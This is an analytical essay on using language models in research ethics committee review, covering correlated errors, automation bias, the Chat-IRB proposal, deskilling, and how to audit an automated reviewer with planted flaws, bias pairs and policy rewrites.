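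The reply is weaker across studies. Suppose ten studies have the same kind of flaw and go to ten different central committees. If the committees err independently, about seven will catch it, and the others could learn from them. If all ten use the same model and it can't detect that kind of flaw, the model would probably miss it in every study, and nobody would learn that it was a flaw. Central committees still differ, though. In Japan, according to *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, reviewers for certified boards address different elements of a study even when they work in the same field.

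A developer can also correct a model everywhere at once, whereas retraining hundreds of committees would take years. In the risk-scale example, an office that knew the model rated studies 1.5 points too high could subtract 1.5 from every rating. This would reduce the error from 2.34 to 0.09, far below that of five committees. A committee's noise can't be removed this way, because nobody knows in advance whether its next rating will be too high or too low.

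But the office would first have to discover the bias, and the bias would have to be stable. If the model rated interview studies 1.5 points too high and drug trials 1.5 points too low, its average bias over equal numbers of each would be zero, and subtracting one number from every rating would not help. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to detect, because outcomes depend directly on its ranking. That is plausible if somebody tests the algorithm. Without tests, disagreement between committees is one of the few signs that something is wrong, and a shared model makes that sign less reliable. A mistaken correction would also reach every committee at once, and an update would not help participants in studies already approved.

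Correcting values is harder because people may disagree about whether a change is a correction. Even a clear decision may have uneven effects. *Twenty years of sex and gender science in health research* reports that reviews after the 1993 law found researchers had applied its inclusion requirements inconsistently. A software update would probably take effect more uniformly than that law did, but this is an advantage only if the update is right.

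Using several models should help somewhat, and we can roughly estimate how much from the measured correlations. If two strong models each miss 10 percent of flaws and their errors are independent, 1 percent of flaws would get past both. With the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found among three leading models, about 6 percent would get past both, so the second model would catch less than half of the flaws the first one misses.

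A weaker model might do better as the second reviewer. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and weaker open models had a correlation of only 0.07. If a weaker model misses 30 percent of flaws and its errors have that correlation with the strong model's, about 4 percent of flaws will get past both. But the weaker model would probably raise more false alarms, and committee members might start to ignore it.

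Variety can also reduce accuracy when reviewers vote instead of pooling their objections. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for the mixed panel of eleven, although the mixed panel had a much higher effective number. In another test, on safety judgments, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3 percent compared with 68 percent. So an institution that wants several models to catch more flaws should let each model raise objections, and should not let a majority dismiss an objection.

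These estimates use correlations from other tasks. The most important correlation for ethics review is between a model's misses and those of the committee that uses it, and nobody has measured it. If these misses were independent, a model that misses 10 percent of flaws and a committee that misses 30 percent would together miss only 3 percent, provided that members kept reading protocols as carefully as before.

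## Dividing the work between committee members and the model

Committee members who use a model may read protocols less carefully because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In ethics review, the most dangerous form of this bias is probably assuming that anything the model didn't flag is fine.

If members act on every real flaw the model flags, a flaw gets through only when both miss it:

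joint miss rate = model's miss rate × members' miss rate on what the model did not flag

Using invented figures, the table applies this to a committee that misses 30 percent of flaws when it works alone. In the last column, members have become less careful and miss 80 percent of the flaws the model leaves out.

| Kind of flaw | Model misses | Both miss, members as careful as before | Both miss, members relaxed |
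|---|---|---|---|
| Model is good at it | 10% | 3% | 8% |
| Model is mediocre at it | 50% | 15% | 40% |
| Model is bad at it | 90% | 27% | 72% |

Over-reliance does little damage in the top row, where even members who read nothing would let through only 10 percent. In the bottom row, the committee does more than twice as badly as it did without the model. The bottom row is realistic, since Boehringer Ingelheim's system missed 98 of 108 restrictions on the reuse of participants' data. Amugongo and colleagues, who tested that system, want people to verify its answers but warn that automation bias may arise even then. Members who know only a model's average accuracy can't tell where to keep reading closely.

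### The Chat-IRB proposal

The most detailed plan for sharing the work is the six-step one in *Chat-IRB*, where Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues propose building a separate model for each committee. They had not built one when they wrote the paper, and they call for pilot studies.

1. Collect the committee's past protocols, consent forms, letters and minutes, along with policies, laws and the research ethics literature, and check them for bias and confidential material.
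2. Choose a general model to build on. A small open model can run on the institution's own servers, which gives it more control over sensitive files.
3. Fine-tune the model twice, on general rules and literature and then on the institution's own procedures and decisions.
4. Add retrieval, so that the model can look up policies, guidelines and earlier cases.
5. Test it against past human decisions on similar protocols, and ask staff, members and lawyers whether its output is useful and fair.
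6. After launch, compare its output with the committee's final decisions, find out why members departed from it, and retrain it on the differences.

The finished model would have four uses.

| Use | What the model produces | In the opioid study |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Gaps, possible ethical concerns and a suggested level of review | The consent form omits the duty to report abuse |
| Preliminary review | A summary, relevant precedents and a tentative weighing of risks and benefits | A two-page report that members read before the meeting |
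| Consistency checking | Departures from precedent or policy, and mismatches between documents | The committee allowed $150 in a similar study last year and now wants to refuse it |
| Decision support | Answers, with sources, to questions that members ask during discussion | Which state laws let a 17-year-old consent to addiction care? |

People would still make the difficult judgments and every determination. But under the first two uses, the model would suggest a level of review and weigh risks against benefits before any member had formed an opinion. This would give it considerable influence over decisions that formally belong to others.

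### Training on a committee's own decisions

Porsdam Mann and colleagues think that training on local material largely answers the worry that a model will ignore local conditions. They expect committees to keep differing, especially over social research, where harms such as a damaged reputation are hard to quantify. Each committee might also become more consistent in its own decisions. If that happened, the model would do roughly what a careful institution should want, reducing chance variation while preserving reasonable differences in values.

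Fine-tuning also copies a committee's bad habits, and a model cannot distinguish a regular mistake from a value. If a committee had always wrongly counted payment as a direct benefit to the child, as one chair in ten did in Shah and colleagues' survey, its model would learn to do the same. *Chat-IRB* acknowledges the general problem, noting that a model may overlook the ethical significance of groups that past reviews neglected. It proposes bias testing, audits and feedback from a range of people, which should help with a bias that someone thinks to look for.

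Files also contain only the local knowledge that somebody wrote down. A member of the committee in Klitzman's interviews knew that a hospital accepted only private patients. Once the minutes record that fact, retrieval can bring it up for every later study at the hospital, which is better than relying on memory. But the model would not have supplied the fact the first time, and it would keep repeating it after the hospital changed its policy.

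Some committees won't have enough files to train a model on. *Rewriting the ethical review rule book using artificial intelligence* (Kombe, 2025) describes building a model for ethics review in Africa and names access to historical data as a major hurdle. A model tailored with little local data would presumably behave much like the general model it was built on, which many other committees may also use.

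The sixth step has a subtler flaw. Suppose the model and an independent committee would disagree on 20 of 100 protocols, but members see the model's output first and go along with it in 15 of those 20 cases. The audit then shows 95 percent agreement, and only five corrections go into the training data. The other 15 decisions are included as the committee's own, although they came from the model. Retraining on them reinforces the model's existing judgments, so measured agreement will probably rise whether or not the decisions improve.

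A committee could avoid most of this by hiding the model's output on a random fifth of protocols until after the determination, and using only those cases as feedback. In the example, that would yield about four disagreements per 100 protocols. This is slow, but the disagreements would reflect the committee's independent judgment.

In an interview about *Chat-IRB*, Joel Seah says committees should feel free to disregard past decisions that now look mistaken, and for that reason prefers the term "decision summary" to "precedent". Seah wants committees to audit their stored decisions and label the biased ones for both the model and its users. Seah also argues that bias is easier to correct in a model than in a person, who may not change after being told about it. That seems right for a model whose output somebody monitors, but only if the institution can still recognize bias after its members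 have been reading the model's advice for years.

### Arguments about how much to delegate

WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) has a short chapter on using AI in ethics review. It lists four possible benefits: less inconsistency within and between committees, faster review, more time for members to learn, and quick access to precedents and principles. It also lists six risks. Models make things up, they may leak confidential files, and reviewers may defer to them. No single model can support every member's specialized role, and principles from one region may not suit another. Finally, AI could replace the conversations committees have with one another and with researchers, which WHO wants to keep because they improve studies.

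A model that makes committees agree cannot also adapt fully to each committee's circumstances. A single national model would lose much of that adaptation but keep more agreement between committees than tailored models in the style of Chat-IRB. WHO leans toward tailored models but notes that committees in poorer countries may find them harder to obtain. It also warns that researchers could use the same tools to avoid phrases that would be flagged.

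Models may be used in review even if a committee refuses to adopt one. WHO thinks some committee members probably use commercial chatbots already. If so, those committees are dividing work between members and models without having decided to, and the chair may not know.

Hosseini and colleagues, some of whom work for a commercial review company and an accrediting body, want people to keep the final decision. They worry that handing ethical planning and oversight to AI could weaken people's ethical understanding. But their rule doesn't specify how much people must think before deciding, so a chair who signs whatever the model drafts would still be making the final decision. Seah points out in the interview that human participation in an AI-assisted judgment can range from substantial to practically none.

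Seah (2025), in *Should RECs Defer to GenAI in Rendering Ethical Judgements?*, a conference talk, argues for going further. The argument has four premises:

- Committees ought to make appropriate ethical judgments.
- Doing so takes moral expertise, meaning the knowledge and skill to identify competing considerations and weigh them.
- Most committees lack it, because they appoint scientists, lawyers, religious leaders and lay people but seldom ethicists.
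- A reliable model with a broad knowledge of ethics would probably have more of it than they do.

Committees should therefore use such a model to help them judge. Seah thinks intuition and experience are not enough for a country's first trial to deliberately infect volunteers, or for lethal research where euthanasia is legal.

The third premise is plausible, and anyone who rejects the conclusion should have some other plan for committees without an ethicist. The fourth has little support. Seah cites chatbots modeled on particular philosophers, but nobody has shown that they improve protocol review. Seah's chart of expertise also puts Kant and Bentham together near the top. Models of those two would often give opposite advice, so expertise in moral argument would not by itself settle what a committee should do. In the conclusion, Seah argues only for assistance, although the title is about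 deference. The two differ because a committee member can learn a great deal from a model's arguments and still vote the other way.

In *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* (Kusterbeck, 2025), Seah notes that doctors who use a diagnostic model have the training to question it, but committee members may lack the expertise to question a model's ethics. The lack of expertise that makes the model attractive therefore also makes members poor supervisors of it. Seah treats deference to the model as a stopgap until committees appoint ethicists, but an institution might well feel less urgency about paying for an ethicist once the stopgap appeared to work.

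Simon Kolstoe, who worked with Trace to measure the inconsistency of British committees, argues in The Conversation's *AI could transform ethics committees* that any tool that can help people reach better ethical decisions should be explored and used. It is difficult to establish which tools can do this.

### Committees in poorer countries

The dispute is sharpest over low- and middle-income countries, where some committees have few trained members. Moodley, Malpani and Reis raise concerns about resources, automation bias and the review of research in those countries. Three people with the same surnames worked on the WHO report, so their article and the report are probably not independent. WHO also considers over-reliance a particular risk where members are still learning to review, and wants to build their skills first.

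In their reply, *Chat-IRB for LMICs* (2026), Seah and colleagues accept that these committees will probably face greater hurdles but see four opportunities. Building the models would encourage investment in local research ethics scholarship, which would also serve as training data. The tools could teach members at any hour if foreign funding for training disappeared. They could also supply a minimum acceptable standard of review when time is short. Finally, a national model could help stop foreign researchers from seeking out a lenient committee or moving studies abroad to escape stricter rules.

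The minimum standard is the most persuasive of these claims. Kombe waited nine months for ethics approval of a master's thesis and received one comment, and a competent model would almost certainly have been faster. The claim about teaching is less certain. HEJNU's *Dual review published in PLOS Digital Health finds AI holds promise* reports that a systematic review of AI tools for building research capacity in such countries found only eight eligible studies, all with significant methodological limitations. A national model would also concentrate errors, and a committee with no trained members could not catch them. The countries with the most to gain from a model may therefore also have the fewest people able to notice when it is wrong.

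### Experiments on reliance

No published experiment seems to have measured automation bias in ethics committees, so the evidence comes from other decisions. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*, gave Americans a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. Before answering, each participant read advice written by ChatGPT. Their judgments shifted toward the advice, whether it was for or against the sacrifice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. About four in five said they would have reached the same judgment without it, which cannot be true of all of them. The chatbot was an early one and the participants were not experts, but the result gives reason to doubt that an "AI-generated" label will protect committee members from undue influence.

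A model's bad advice can mislead experts too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. Both groups received a model's recommendations on six cases, but one group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of them. That group's diagnostic scores averaged about 73 percent, compared with about 85 percent for the group given sound recommendations, although all the doctors had taken a course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial did not include doctors working without a model, so it measures the harm of bad advice and not the overall effect of having advice. Bad advice could be harder to catch in ethics review, because committee members have nothing as definite as a test result against which to check a weak argument about undue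 influence.

*Chat-IRB* proposes to counter over-reliance with training, reminders that the model can be wrong, and rules on when human judgment takes precedence. The results above give some reason to doubt that training and reminders will be enough. Explanations may not help either, since *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that they made people more likely to accept a model's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Seah says a model's visible reasoning can help readers spot invented facts and errors of logic, but only if they have enough expertise, and warns against treating it as a cure-all.

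Having committee members form a judgment before they see the model's looks more promising, though it has drawbacks. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before relying on a model, for example by deciding for themselves first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterward, even when it was right. Committing to an answer first therefore protects people from bad advice partly by making them less likely to accept any advice.

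The largest relevant experiment is a randomized trial in scientific peer review, in which James Zou and collaborators gave AI assistance to human reviewers on about 20,000 reviews (Stanford University, 2026). The reviewers wrote their own reviews, and the model then suggested improvements, such as making a vague criticism specific. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar et al., 2025) reports that, in this trial, 27 percent of reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and that blinded evaluators judged the revised reviews more informative. The model commented on the reviews, while the reviewers still judged the papers. An ethics office could easily do something similar by having a model check whether the committee's letter explains each change the committee demands.

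### Loss of skill

Over-reliance can also harm the reviews that people do without the model. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. The finding also may not apply to ethics review, which requires a quite different skill and is practiced less often. A colonoscopist does the same visual search many times a week, while a committee member may review a few protocols a month.

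*Chat-IRB* raises the same worry about ethical sensitivity, which members may exercise less if they believe the model has already done the difficult part of the review. Seah answers in the talk that committees without moral expertise are already in a bad position. That reply is weaker when a committee has skills to lose. A chair who is good at spotting identifiable recordings learned by reading many protocols, and new members who read only summaries may never learn to do it. Even routine checking may be useful practice, so an institution that automates it should give new members another way to read whole files.

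### A ladder of tasks

The choice is easier to discuss as a series of steps, each of which gives the model more influence over the determination.

| The model's task | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the file is complete | Staff can easily verify the result | "No gaps found" can look like ethical clearance |
| Summarize the protocol | Helps members with long, technical documents | What it puts first or leaves out directs the discussion |
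| List possible ethical problems | May raise what the committee would miss | Long lists distract, and short ones reassure |
| Compare a planned decision with past ones | Makes the committee explain departures | Favors old mistakes over new insights |
| Recommend the level of review | Fast, and reduces a well-documented kind of variation | A wrong "exempt" ends most scrutiny of the study |
| Draft the weighing of risks and benefits | Gives members a position to dispute | Applies the model's values in ways that are hard to see |
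| Recommend the determination | Might outperform a weak committee | Members may simply ratify it |

The table ranks the choice of review level higher than many people would. In Kusterbeck's article, Challace Pahlevan-Ibrekic, a director of regulatory affairs at a US research institute, lists both intake classification and completeness checks as low-risk, high-reward tasks for AI. Classification is quick, but if the model mistakenly sends the opioid interviews to a single expedited reviewer, no later step is likely to correct the mistake. A reasonable compromise is to let the model move a study up to fuller review but never down. The worst result would then be an unnecessary meeting, although too many of those would bring back the delays the model was supposed to reduce.

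The evidence on what models catch supports using them for completeness checks and, with more caution, for lists of possible problems. Summaries are riskier than they look, because the Michigan tool described benefits more accurately than risks. Comparing decisions with precedent is useful mainly after members have formed their own views. There is hardly any evidence from real protocols for the last two tasks, so a committee that gives them to a model should treat this as an experiment.

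### Three orders of work

The same list of problems can have different effects depending on when members see it.

| Order | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Model first: members read its report, then the protocol | Saves the most time | Members look where the model points |
| Member first: members record their views, then open the model's list | Keeps an independent reading and shows what the model changed | Saves little reading time, and members may resist good advice |
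| Challenger: the committee votes, then the model argues against the decision | Leaves the discussion untouched | Members may not want to reopen a settled question |

Having the model review first suits the office's checks on paperwork, where an independent opinion adds little. It is a poor choice for value judgments, because members who first read the model's comment that a study's payment to participants is troubling will find it hard to know whether they would have thought so themselves.

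A challenger should argue against refusals as well as approvals, because a wrongly rejected study leaves no injured participant to complain. It would work best on the few studies where a mistake could do serious harm. If a model had to object to every decision, most of its objections would be written only to meet that requirement, and members would soon learn, rightly, to dismiss them. The committee would also have to delay its decision letter until members had read the challenge, and vote again if they changed their minds.

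Member-first review seems the best default for ethical questions. In an invented example using the opioid study, two members at each of the ten sites read the whole protocol separately and record their concerns and a provisional view. Staff open the model's list only after both members have done this. At the meeting, the committee discusses the members' concerns before the model's additions, and the chair notes the source of each point.

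Seven of the ten committees notice that named recordings are kept on an unencrypted laptop. The model flags this too, so the other three committees add the point and every site gets encryption. One committee has overlooked its state's law on reporting abuse. The model retrieves the statute, a member reads it to check the model's description, and only that site's consent form changes.

Three committees object to the $150 payment unprompted. The model then flags it for all ten, and two more committees want to cut it. The chairs of those two ask what in the study or the site supports the change. One committee points out that local wages are low, so $150 would be unusually tempting there, and keeps its objection. The other can only say that the model raised it, and drops the point. If the model had gone first, all ten committees would have started with the payment already flagged, and nobody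 could have told the three original objections from the rest.

Under the earlier assumptions, an average of three sites would go ahead with the laptop flaw if the committees worked alone, and one if they all relied on the model. If members reviewed first and then consulted the model, the average would be 0.3, provided that members and the model miss the flaw independently and members accept every correct flag. Some flaws are probably hard for both members and the model to see, so the real figure would be higher.

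Twenty people still have to read the protocol in full, which will disappoint anyone who wanted the model mainly to save time. Members may start to skim once they know the model will give them a list. The office can check for this using its record of what they found before opening the list. If the share of confirmed problems they find on their own falls from seven in ten to four in ten, they are leaving more of the reading to the model.

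## Auditing an automated ethics reviewer

Before ten committees let a model add to their lists of concerns, someone should check that it finds concerns that members miss. The audit described here has four steps: stating what the system is supposed to do, building the tests, measuring the results, and monitoring the system once committees use it. No published audit of an ethics review tool seems to cover all four. Much of the evidence on how to carry out these steps comes from other tasks, such as grading chatbots' answers.

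### Step 1: State the claim and the serious failures

A testable claim about the system names the task, the kind of study and the standard. "The system helps committees make better decisions" is too vague to test. For the opioid interviews, the claim could be that after two members have recorded their concerns, the system finds at least half of the serious problems they missed and adds no more than two unfounded concerns per protocol. The claim covers the whole system, including the model version, its instructions, its settings and the documents it can search, because a change to any of these can change the output.

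The committee should set the audit's numerical standards before it sees any results. *Navigating the ethical landscape of scholarly publishing*, which tested Gemini and DeepSeek on archived authorship disputes, publicly registered its plan in advance. An ethics office that registered its standards this way could not quietly lower them after a poor result.

Members also need to agree on how serious each kind of miss would be.

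| Grade | Meaning | Example in the opioid study |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Could lead to serious injury, arrest or violence, or enroll people without valid consent | Named recordings on an unencrypted laptop |
| Major | Weakens a required safeguard | The consent form omits the duty to report abuse |
| Minor | Causes confusion but little risk | Two documents give different interview lengths |

A test for missed flaws would not reveal some serious failures. The system might invent a statute, send a confidential file to an outside company, or recommend treating a risky study as exempt. The office should list these failures too.

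### Step 2: Build four test sets

The first set consists of protocols with planted flaws. *Tampered ML* (2026) shows a good way to make them. It took machine-learning experiments from published papers and inserted one realistic flaw into each design. Human reviewers then saw the original and altered versions side by side, unlabeled, and chose the sounder one. After learning what the flaw was, they rated it valid, ambiguous or invalid.

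An ethics office could test an automated reviewer by adding flaws to protocols it has already approved, leaving out any flaw that human reviewers do not accept as real. This would avoid the kind of dispute Goldman and Katz had with a chair who thought scientific design was not the committee's job. The unaltered protocols can be used to count false alarms, although a few may contain real flaws that the committee overlooked.

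The test protocols should include flaws that are hard to see. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model looked for faults that researchers had planted in 24 programs that predict patients' outcomes. It missed one, the smallest of the reversed risk factors. A conventional audit script found all 24. An ethics audit should also run a plain checklist or database search on the same protocols, to see whether the simpler tool does as well.

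The second set consists of archived protocols on which several committees gave opinions, like those from the Health Research Authority's exercises. Some of the recorded disagreement will come from careless reading. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) had AI safety researchers score research proposals separately, discuss their differences in pairs and then revise their scores. Estimated agreement rose from 53 to 68 percent with discussion and the removal of judgments that people didn't feel strongly confident about. The transcripts showed that some people had misread a proposal, while others disagreed about whether a technique would work.

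For their final test, Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons with a clear difference in scores. On these 92 pairs, people agreed with the reference judgments an estimated 77 percent of the time and the best model 60 percent. This filtering makes sense for testing whether a model can recognize the better proposal. But an ethics office should keep contested protocols as a separate group, because without them it could not test how the model handles disagreement.

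Published cases are also a problem because the model may have been trained on them. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) rewrote moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum, asked a model three times whether each came from that forum, and kept only the 7.2 percent it never identified. An office's own confidential files are safer, as long as nobody has used them to fine-tune the system.

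The third set consists of matched pairs, which test whether a feature that should not matter changes the judgment. For the opioid study, the office could write two versions of one site's protocol. In one, the researchers recruit through a clinic in a mostly white neighborhood, and in the other through a clinic in a mostly Black one. Both versions state the same local wage, population and state law, since a difference in any of these could justify a different judgment.

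The office submits each version ten times and counts how often the system objects to the $150 payment. Suppose it objects in two runs for the white neighborhood and nine for the Black one. If the neighborhood made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 0.5 percent of the time, so the result is strong evidence of bias on this protocol. Repeating the test at the other nine sites would add little, because all the sites' files are nearly identical.

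A general conclusion requires pairs from different studies. Suppose the office writes 30 pairs and the system treats both versions alike in 20. In nine it objects only to the version with the Black neighborhood, and in one only to the version with the white neighborhood. If the system had no tendency either way, a split at least this uneven among the ten pairs it treated differently would happen about 2 percent of the time. The office should then conclude that the system probably treats the neighborhoods differently.

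The fourth set contains cases where local law or custom should change the answer. The office could place the opioid interviews in a state where every adult must report suspected child abuse, and then in a state where only members of certain professions must. The system passes only if its advice changes and it cites the right statute. To test for custom, the office could use a study of refugees for whom a signed consent form is dangerous.

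*Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) checked models' answers against Chinese rules on reproductive ethics and found unsafe or misleading advice in up to 30 percent of cases. Every model was also poor at citing the relevant rules, which is a reason to score citations separately. Offices may not have to write all the local cases themselves. *PsychEthicsBench* (2026) drew its questions on mental health ethics from guidelines and sample materials that Australian regulators had already published. Another useful test is to remove a statute from the document store and repeat the question. The system should then report that it could not find the law.

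### Step 3: Measure misses and false alarms

A system that catches every planted flaw may still miss some real ones, and the number of flaws in the test limits how much a perfect score can prove. If the system misses a share *p* of critical flaws, it will catch all of *n* independent ones with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

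95 percent upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Critical flaws planted | Upper bound if the system misses none | Upper bound if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

If the system misses none of 60 flaws in a test, its true miss rate could still be nearly 5 percent. At that rate, if the committees using it receive 200 protocols with critical flaws each year, it could miss about ten of them. Lowering this upper bound to 1 percent takes about 300 flaws without a miss, which is a lot of work for one office but feasible for a group of institutions. The bound applies separately to each grade of severity, so a test with 20 critical flaws and 40 minor ones provides little evidence about how often the system misses critical flaws.

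Running the same 60 flaws five times gives 300 results but still tests only 60 flaws. In the test on clinical prediction models, the language model found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but the three runs on each program always agreed. The effective sample was therefore 24 programs, and the 95 percent interval for the detection rate was 80 to 99 percent. Treating the 72 runs as independent would have given a misleadingly narrow interval of about 88 to 99 percent.

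The office should also record where each flaw appears in the system's list, because a tired committee member may never reach a flaw listed fourteenth, even though the audit counts it as caught. In that test, the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs, and the lists had a median of four items.

False alarms make up a smaller share of flags in a test than in practice if critical flaws are more common in the test protocols than in real ones. Suppose the system flags 95 percent of protocols that have a critical flaw and 20 percent of those that do not. In a test with equal numbers of each, 83 percent of its flags would be correct. If only one real protocol in 20 had a critical flaw, about 20 percent of its flags would be correct in practice. The office should recalculate the share of correct flags using its best estimate of how common critical flaws are in ordinary applications.

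An audit should measure repeatability separately. Grohmann notes that researchers have hardly tested such concerns in ethics review. On another task, *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models score chatbot answers ten times each, and at least one rating in five differed from the same model's most frequent score. If a committee runs the system only once per protocol, the system has a 10 percent chance of missing a critical flaw that it finds in nine runs out of ten.

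Grading hundreds of outputs takes time, so an office may want to have other models do it. In their main test, Hossain and colleagues found that ten model judges provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Ignoring the judges' shared errors made one system look significantly better than another in up to 28 percent of comparisons where the evidence did not support that conclusion. The researchers recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy and identify their shared mistakes. For an ethics audit, experienced committee members would have to grade those examples.

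### Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning

The model uses the committee's policy to decide what counts as a problem, so the audit should test whether the model responds to the policy's meaning or to its wording. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in five models acting as safety judges. A safety judge reads a policy and a record of what an AI agent did, for instance while running code for someone, and classifies the conduct as safe or unsafe.

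Weng and colleagues rewrote the policy in three ways that should not affect any verdict. They rearranged sentences, replaced words with equivalents ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), and moved exceptions from the clauses to a section at the front. Three people checked that each rewrite preserved the meaning on six points, including scope, exceptions and burden of proof. Separately, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks, which should change some verdicts.

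Models sometimes change their verdicts even when nothing changes in the prompt. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate at which identical reruns disagreed:

extra changes = changes after a rewrite − changes between identical reruns

| Judge | Identical reruns that disagree | Extra changes, average of equivalent rewrites | Extra changes, worst equivalent rewrite | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
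|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 10.4% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 0.0% | 59.0% |

When the policy became more lenient, 515 of the 516 changed verdicts went from unsafe to safe, so the judges clearly responded to its content. This change altered at least three times as many verdicts as any rewrite that kept the policy's meaning, which appears to contradict Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the judges react to real and meaningless changes with comparable strength. But an error of up to 10 percent from wording alone is still large. Two ethics committees with the same rules in a different order could get different advice from the same model, which would add a new source of arbitrary variation between them.

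Moving the exceptions was the most disruptive rewrite for three of the five judges. Research rules have many exceptions, such as those that let researchers proceed without involving parents, so an ethics office should include this rewrite in its test. The office should also vary details unrelated to the rules. Adding version numbers and review notes to the policy changed 2.5 to 10.5 percent of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe.

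GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable of the five judges, changed its verdicts no more often after an equivalent rewrite than when rerun. Of the verdicts it did change after a rewrite, 31 percent were on clear cases, compared with 18 to 43 percent for the other four judges. Much of GPT-5.6-sol's 31 percent was probably ordinary randomness. Weng and colleagues combine their measures into a single score, and the 31 percent figure alone lowered GPT-5.6-sol's score from a perfect 1 to 0.54. An ethics audit should report the measures separately, because randomness and sensitivity to wording need different remedies.

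The results also depend on the policy. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini had the fewest extra changes under the main policy and the most under a second one. A vendor's test on another institution's rules is therefore a poor substitute for a test on the committee's own rules. The office could write its policy on parental permission in three equivalent ways, have three members confirm that the versions mean the same thing, and run the reviewer on the same protocols with each version.

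The office should then predict the effects of a real change before making it. If a new state law lets 17-year-olds decide for themselves whether to join interview studies, the system's advice on parental permission should change for 17-year-olds but not for 15-year-olds. Its advice on storing the recordings should not change. Counting both missed and unwarranted changes will show whether the system fails to apply the new law or applies it too broadly.

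### Scoring questions without one right answer

The usual shortcut on value questions is to treat the majority opinion as correct. In Gale and colleagues' test, nine of 12 committees approved the trial with opt-out consent, so a model that recommended approval would get full marks whether it warned that a quarter of committees might refuse the trial or called the consent arrangement uncontroversial.

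Collecting more opinions may not remove such disagreements. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research on a language task in which people kept disagreeing as more of them gave ratings, and noise alone could not explain how much. The audit should therefore compare the model's answer with the whole spread of opinion. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) make this comparison in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* by measuring the average distance between the share of people who give an answer and the share that the model predicts.

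In this invented example, ten committees answer four questions about the opioid study, and two models estimate how many of the ten would say yes.

| Question | Committees saying yes | Model A's estimate | Model B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 17-year-olds join without a parent's permission? | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| May 15-year-olds? | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Is the $150 payment acceptable? | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Must the researchers encrypt the recordings? | 10 | 10 | 10 |

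Both models match the majority on every question. Model A's estimates are wrong by an average of 2.5 committees and Model B's by 0.75. Model A treats three contested questions as settled, and a committee relying on it would not learn from it that others disagree. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) found the same problem when models rated the severity of cyberbullying. Two models that matched the majority equally often could differ greatly in how well they matched the spread of judgments.

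Ten opinions give only a rough estimate of that spread. If six of ten committees say yes, the share among all similar committees could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent. A small error on one question therefore means little, so the office should average the error over many questions.

Russo and colleagues compared models with people on 1,618 everyday dilemmas. The models matched people on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the share of GPT models' answers that called the conduct acceptable differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points. A model that always gave the same answer would be off by about 50 points. Even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually that the conduct was acceptable. The models' explanations also drew on a narrower range of values. Their ten most common values made up 82 percent of all the values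 they mentioned, compared with 35 percent for people. The people were commenters on a Reddit forum, so the models might match ethics committees better or worse.

Ni and colleagues estimated how people's answers would vary in two ways: they asked models directly what share of people would give a particular answer, or ran the models ten times and counted the answers. On items that divided people, asking directly gave the better estimate in 98 percent of comparisons. To estimate disagreement among committees, the office should therefore ask the model how many of ten committees would object, rather than run it ten times and treat each run as a committee.

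Ni and colleagues also found that models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did worse than ordinary chat models on those items on which people disagreed. In a small sample, the reasoning models' predictions usually rested on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way. The models date from 2025 and the tasks involved hate speech, emotions and chatbot answers, so an ethics office should test its own system before drawing conclusions. But it should not assume that a model better at mathematics is also better at predicting disagreement.

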